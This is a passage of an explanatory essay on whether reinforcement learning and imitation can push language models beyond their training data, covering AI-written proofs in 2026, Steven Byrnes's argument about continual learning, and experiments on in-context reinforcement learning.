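These opposite findings can both be right, according to Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pre-trained small models on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved single attempts but not the share solved within 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, the models also solved more of the longer problems within 128 attempts. Training problems that were much too hard brought no such gain.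 Released models usually undergo reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which their pre-training already covered heavily, so one would expect it to improve single attempts there without extending the range of problems they can solve.

The disagreement is also partly about words. A language model gives nearly every possible text some tiny probability, so in a strict sense no solution is ever new to it. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will write a correct proof about once in 10^15 attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises the success rate to 99% per step, the model will succeed in about 61% of attempts. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, but the model can now write a proof that nobody could have got from it before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues in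 a similar way that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities. Reinforcement learning does create them under the definition of capability used for the adding machines, which depends on how reliably a system succeeds.

Sharpening doesn't always require further training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Karan and Du, who sampled solutions from a base model, strongly favouring those to which it already assigned high probability. This is similar to lowering the temperature, but it applies to the whole solution instead of one token at a time. On a standard set of maths problems, the base model sampled this way came close to the results of reinforcement learning.

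### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved problems that no one whose writing they learned from had been able to solve. Scott Aaronson noted in an August blog post, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, that an internal OpenAI model had solved another ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One of them, which Aaronson's colleague Henry Yuen had worked on as a student, concerns repeated games between players who share quantum states. In November Aaronson wrote about AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI had released. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s.

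Since no one had found these proofs before, the systems can't have copied them. But the results aren't examples of transcendence as Zhang and colleagues define it, because imitation was only the first stage of the systems' training. Several of the processes described above may have contributed. A proof might combine techniques from fields that no single mathematician knows well, which would be generalisation of the kind that Abreu and colleagues tested with two-step facts. Further training may have made each step reliable enough for a long argument to be correct. Mathematics also has nearly as clear a test of success as Go. A computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language, so a system can make many attempts and keep one that passes.

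The proofs alone can't show how much each of these mattered. To isolate imitation's contribution, researchers would have to give the base model the same problems, the same number of attempts and the same way to check its work. Even if the base model failed, imitation might still have been essential, because further training can reinforce a good step only if the model sometimes takes it.

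## Can imitation reproduce the ability to learn?

Reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the people it first imitated, but only while developers keep training it. Once they stop, the model's parameters no longer change, whereas people go on learning for decades. Since models have copied so much else from records of behaviour, one might hope that training a model on a record of a learner improving would produce a model that keeps improving by itself.

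Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argued in March 2026 that imitation won't reproduce the ability to learn continually. In his essay "You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn", continual learning means getting better throughout one's existence, as people do.

### Watching a network learn Breakout

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q-network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning. In one of them, Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. The network estimates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in a situation *s*, which is the total reward it expects to follow, with later rewards counting for less. When an action earns a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, the basic update is

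$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The expression in brackets measures how far off the old estimate was, *γ* discounts later rewards, and *α* sets the size of the correction. The deep Q-network makes these corrections by changing its parameters.

Suppose that a transformer watches a deep Q-network play Breakout over a million iterations, from random play to skilled play, and learns to predict its moves. Someone then freezes the transformer's parameters and lets it play. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the real network might, until it played far better than its teacher ever did and in quite different ways. He thinks it wouldn't, for these reasons:

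1. A real learner permanently changes its parameters, and later changes build on earlier ones. It can start from nothing and end up doing things that nobody showed it.
2. The imitator's parameters are frozen when it plays. Its activations would have to do the work that millions of parameter changes did in the teacher.
3. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program, and would find the teacher's learning algorithm among them. Training a transformer can only find the transformer that best predicts the teacher's moves. Byrnes doesn't expect any transformer to reproduce, in its activations, a different network going through millions of updates.
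4. Searching for the right learning algorithm directly is too expensive. By Byrnes's estimate, even ambitious searches in the literature choose among about 2^100 candidates. A choice among that many supplies only 100 bits, far less information than the source code of a learning algorithm contains.
5. The only practical way to get the result of millions of updates is therefore to carry them out, and a system that does so is running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it.

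Byrnes does accept that a model can imitate a little learning. He cites a 2022 paper by von Oswald and colleagues, which shows that a transformer's activations can reproduce a few steps of parameter updates. He thinks a language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory. But he thinks it can't imitate the process that changed Joe, at least not well enough to imitate someone who spends years building a field that is absent from the training data.

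He says he isn't arguing that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also takes no position on how much imitation contributes to today's leading models, or on whether developers could add continual learning to a language model by some other method.

### Notes, and a textbook without the background

Much of the discussion under the essay was about a way to get around the second premise. A commenter called Alex pointed out that a language model can write notes and reread them. For example, after a difficult bug, it could note where to look first next time.

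Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which developers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data. They then put linear algebra textbooks in the model's prompt and ask it hard questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix is can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors. A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she studied, until the sentences made sense. The model wouldn't change, so each time it produced a token, it would read every page as a beginner, including its own notes. Byrnes doesn't think it would help to add the notes that the nineteenth-century mathematician Arthur Cayley made while inventing the matrix.

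Alex answered that the model doesn't start completely afresh. A transformer stores the activations it computed for earlier text and can use them when processing later tokens. Alex saw no principled difference between using stored activations and using updated parameters to produce the next token.

But information travels differently in a transformer. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced for the current and earlier tokens. If the model works something out in its top layer, the bottom layers can't use it until the model has written it as a token. Byrnes argued that this leaves too few steps for concepts that build on one another, while Alex argued that writing tokens removes the limit.

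By a rough calculation, each seems partly right. A model with 100 layers can take about 100 sequential steps in one pass, whereas the deep Q-network took something like a million. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, though, it can also take a million steps (100 × 10,000). But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, from the top of the network back to the bottom. A small network with a million parameters of 16 bits each would take nearly a million tokens to write out once, and its parameters change at every update. So the model has enough steps, but the text it writes has to be an extremely condensed version of whatever it has learned.

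Alex thought reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes that suit its own early layers, try several explanations of an idea, and notice which ones fail. Alex conceded that this could be messy and very inefficient, and that current models are bad at it. Byrnes replied that a model's notes are just a longer textbook, and that no textbook could explain eigenvectors to such a model in one pass.

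A model doesn't need to understand eigenvectors to write a useful next token. If it knew school algebra, it could follow a textbook's method one line at a time. To find the eigenvalues of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), it would solve (2 − *λ*)² − 1 = 0 and get 1 and 3. Byrnes accepts that a model could in principle carry out any computation this way without understanding it, but he doesn't think it could realistically invent new mathematics like that. Nobody appears to have tested how far written steps would take the model. The experiment would be expensive because it requires training a large model from scratch on text that excludes linear algebra and most of modern physics, statistics and computer science.

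For now Byrnes relies on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and some people doing very original work report that language models fall back on familiar concepts. He also wrote that mathematicians had not seen models come up with useful new conceptual frames. That observation is weaker evidence since the AI-written proofs of autumn 2026, although a proof doesn't show whether the system needed a concept absent from its training.

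Another commenter worried that the argument proves too much. Ten years ago, it might have persuaded people that a transformer could never do a software task that takes an expert eight hours, since the expert has to learn an unfamiliar code base to do it. Byrnes answered that a model trained on billions of lines of code doesn't need to learn anything new for such a task. He may be right, but then almost no success in a field covered by the training data could count as evidence against his view. An experiment that left a field out of the training data would therefore be useful.

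### Is imitation to blame?

One commenter agreed with Byrnes that there was a limit but disagreed about its cause, attributing it to the transformer's fixed depth. A transformer with *D* layers can carry out only about *D* successive updates in one pass, however it was trained, so on this account reinforcement learning would run into the same limit.

Byrnes largely accepts this. He says his reasoning supports the broader claim that no kind of training can teach a frozen model to learn continually. A recurrent network, which passes its internal state from each step to the next, doesn't have the same limit on depth. With a state of a billion numbers, it could in principle store another learner's parameters and update them. Byrnes thinks training would never find such a solution in practice, and that the solution would be hugely inefficient if training did find it. The argument about depth doesn't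 support that belief, which is a separate guess about what training can find.

Other commenters suggested putting what a model learns back into its parameters. One of them, mishka, pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026. In Doc-to-LoRA, a second network reads a document and immediately generates a small set of changes to the language model's parameters, without further training. mishka acknowledged that this isn't imitation learning as such. Byrnes doesn't count it as real continual learning, which he says requires building new knowledge on top of earlier new knowledge, indefinitely. More generally, he says that if a program keeps updating the parameters, the learning comes from that program and not from imitation.

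That reply makes part of his conclusion true by definition. In a separate discussion, a critic objected that a model could use imitation to identify which learning algorithm to run, and would then be running it as a result of imitation. Byrnes agreed that this works in principle if the designers start with a family of learning algorithms that includes the teacher's.

A tiny example shows how. Suppose a teacher estimates the value *V* of pulling a lever and reports its estimate after each pull. Every pull pays 1, the estimate starts at 0, and the designers of the copy know that the teacher uses the update

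$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(1 - V)$$

but not the value of *α*. The first report is 0.1, so *α* must be 0.1, and after *n* pulls the estimate is 1 − 0.9^*n*. If the record stops after five pulls, the best estimate in it is 0.41. A copy with *α* = 0.1 can carry on and reaches 0.99 after 44 pulls. It goes on improving long after its record ends, but only because its designers supplied the update rule and left imitation to find one number. Their assumption does most of the work.

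### Training a transformer on learning histories

Researchers have also tried to get a transformer to pick up an update rule that nobody built into it. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, proposed the following method:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and save everything that happens, from the first clumsy attempts to the last skilled ones.
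2. Train a transformer to predict each action from the history before it.
3. Freeze the transformer, give it a new task, and let it act. Its own attempts and rewards become the history it reads.

The loss is the one that behaviour cloning uses, except that the model sees a history *h* covering many attempts as well as the current observation *o*:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t)$$

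The teacher improves during the history, so a model must anticipate that improvement to predict the teacher's next action well. Laskin and colleagues therefore expected the model to learn how to improve, as well as how to act. Researchers call this ability in-context reinforcement learning, because the model improves by trial and error using the history in its context, with no change to its parameters.

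Their simplest task was a bandit, a row of ten levers with unknown payoffs. The teacher used a rule called UCB, which gives each lever a score and pulls the one with the highest. In a common version, the score of lever *a* after *t* pulls in total is

$$\bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where *r̄*ₐ is the lever's average payoff and *n*ₐ is how often the learner has pulled it. The second term favours levers it has rarely tried. After 60 pulls, for example, a lever with an average of 0.6 from 50 pulls scores 1.00, and one with an average of 0.5 from 10 pulls scores 1.40, so the learner pulls the second.

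The best payoffs were on odd-numbered levers in 95% of the training tasks and on even-numbered levers in 95% of the test tasks. A model that had only learned which levers usually had the best payoffs in training would have done badly on the test. The transformer handled the switch better than a rival method that had learned by reinforcement, while a second transformer, trained only on expert play, did poorly. So the first transformer seems to have learned something about how to find a good lever.

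But bandits are an easy case for a transformer. UCB needs only counts and averages, which a transformer can compute from the whole history at once, however long it is. The deep Q-network's parameters after a million updates depend on every earlier update, in order, and no comparable shortcut for computing them is known.

The evidence from the other tasks is more open to doubt. In Dark Room, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid to find an invisible goal, which stays in the same place from one 20-step attempt to the next. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* points out that the Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is. An agent that wandered until it found the reward, then went back to the same place on later attempts, would appear to learn quickly without having a general method of learning.

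Identifying which of the 81 squares contains the goal takes only log₂ 81, or 6.3 bits. A harder version with a hidden key and a hidden door has 6,561 possible tasks, but identifying one still takes only 12.7 bits. *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper* also attributes the worse performance of models trained only on expert play to their training data. Every attempt in the experts' records succeeds, so the records contain no examples of what to do after a failure. A model trained on Dark Room that then learned a task with keys and locked boxes would be much better evidence of a general learning algorithm.

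### The winning strategy or the way of finding it

Laskin and colleagues report that their transformer learned new tasks from less experience than its teacher needed. This could mean that it had learned to learn, but Byrnes offers another explanation. Suppose you watch a friend beat a video game boss after twenty tries over an hour, mostly spent discovering its weak point. You then beat the same boss in five minutes, on your second try. You have learned how to beat that boss without learning how to discover a boss's weak point yourself.

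The same could be true of any imitator that has seen its teacher succeed, and the published procedure of Laskin and colleagues runs each teacher until it reaches the best possible policy. Byrnes proposes a test to distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would cut the record off well before the teacher has finished improving, train an imitator on the shortened record, and let it play the same game. If the imitator has learned how to improve, it should find better strategies than any in the record and pass the record's best score, as the teacher would have done with more time. Its score should level off near where the record ends if it has learned only strategies.

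*Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, a December 2023 workshop paper by Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, seemed for a while to provide such a result. They trained a transformer on the learning history of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. To make one task look like many, they scrambled the inputs and shuffled the actions differently for each copy of the data. A commenter, glazgogabgolab, offered the paper as a counterexample to Byrnes, arguing that the imitator can learn completely new control tasks. When Byrnes asked whether it had ever beaten the best play in its training data, glazgogabgolab pointed to a graph that shows it doing far better than its teacher.

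Byrnes replied that the graph covers only the first 31 attempts, when the teacher was still playing at about chance level, and that the imitator had probably trained on many later ones. glazgogabgolab had made the same assumption after looking at a neighbouring graph, in which an imitator trained on histories compressed eightfold played almost perfectly after about 40 attempts. But 40 attempts in such a history cover about 320 of the teacher's. glazgogabgolab agreed that they had misread the graph. They still thought that other results, in which the imitator adapted to quite different tasks, were some evidence, but they were less confident than before. Byrnes found those results hard to interpret and asked, among other things, how well a random player would do.

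glazgogabgolab also cited OmniRL (2025), whose developers trained it on a huge variety of artificial environments generated by a program. By glazgogabgolab's account, it adapts to standard test tasks unlike anything in its training, and its scores rise with experience as a learner's should. That answers the complaint that the training and test tasks are nearly the same. But it handles only tasks with a limited set of distinct situations and actions, and it doesn't beat a decent PPO agent trained for the task in question. It is therefore evidence of learning that carries over to new tasks, but not of the open-ended improvement that Byrnes has in mind.

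Nobody appears to have published the cut-off test as Byrnes describes it, but *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) comes fairly close. The researchers made artificial learning histories by adding random noise to a demonstrator's actions. A model trained on imperfect histories outperformed the best policy in its data, but it could have done this without finding a new strategy. A model that always picks the most likely action leaves out the random ones, much as the chess models left out weak players' blunders.

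Another commenter on Byrnes's essay tried something similar on a very small scale. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to imitate UCB for 50 steps of a bandit problem, and report that it kept learning until step 100. This is a mild version of the test because the correct rule doesn't change after step 50, but it does show an imitator using a learning rule for more steps than it was trained on.

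Byrnes concludes that nobody has demonstrated in-context reinforcement learning in the sense that matters. His main argument is that if an imitator had found a clever strategy its teacher never used, the researchers would have made that the main result of their paper. This reasoning is plausible, but it is an argument from silence, and when he dismissed the field as a whole, he said he had read three of its papers.

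More recent work has not settled the question. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) examines ordinary language models that read their past attempts and rewards as text, and its subtitle places this closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) addresses a practical weakness of the original method, in which a transformer loses its early experience once the history outgrows its context. A recurrent design might also ease the limit on depth, so it would be especially interesting to run the cut-off test on one.

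### Which claim the evidence supports

The evidence differs greatly between three claims that are easy to confuse: that no imitator can learn to learn, that current transformers can't, and that current training doesn't produce models that do.

Imitation can reproduce a learning rule if the rule is simple enough, or if the designers have already narrowed down the candidates. The copy with one adjustable number and the bandit experiments are simple cases of imitators learning to learn, and Byrnes himself says that an ideal imitator could do it.

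It is much more plausible that current transformers can't imitate a long process of learning. If a transformer has to do all the work in a single pass, its fixed number of layers rules out any process that needs millions of steps in sequence. Once it can write and reread notes, the number of layers no longer rules this out, and the remaining disagreement is about how much understanding can be passed on through text. The linear algebra experiment would test this, at least for one model. The argument doesn't apply to systems that also update their parameters, whatever one calls them. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) aim to have training, rather than people, find a method for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. This isn't imitation, but it bears on Byrnes's broader claim that no kind of training can teach a model to learn continually.

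The evidence best supports the claim that current training doesn't produce open-ended learners, though mostly because nobody has shown that it does. It also suggests that the training data are partly responsible. A commenter on *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* observes that the long texts used to train language models are mostly books and documents, which seldom show anyone failing, getting feedback and learning from it. Experiments on learning histories also show that the choice of record matters:

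- According to *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025), each training extract has to span several attempts, or the ability to improve in context doesn't emerge.
- *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, warns that histories of a strong learner on unchanging tasks may not teach a model to notice when a task has changed.
- Collecting suitable histories can mean training thousands of separate learners, and *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) adds that a model's ability to adapt can fade again as training continues.

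Developers can work on continual learning without waiting for an imitator that learns to learn. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes systems that write notes, retrieve the relevant ones, and later train the model to behave as if the notes were still in its context. These methods may be enough once models are cheap to update, or AI may need something closer to the brain, which learns on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. The essay also points out that a model may not need continual learning to achieve a particular goal. For example, a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but the model can still contribute new insights to it.
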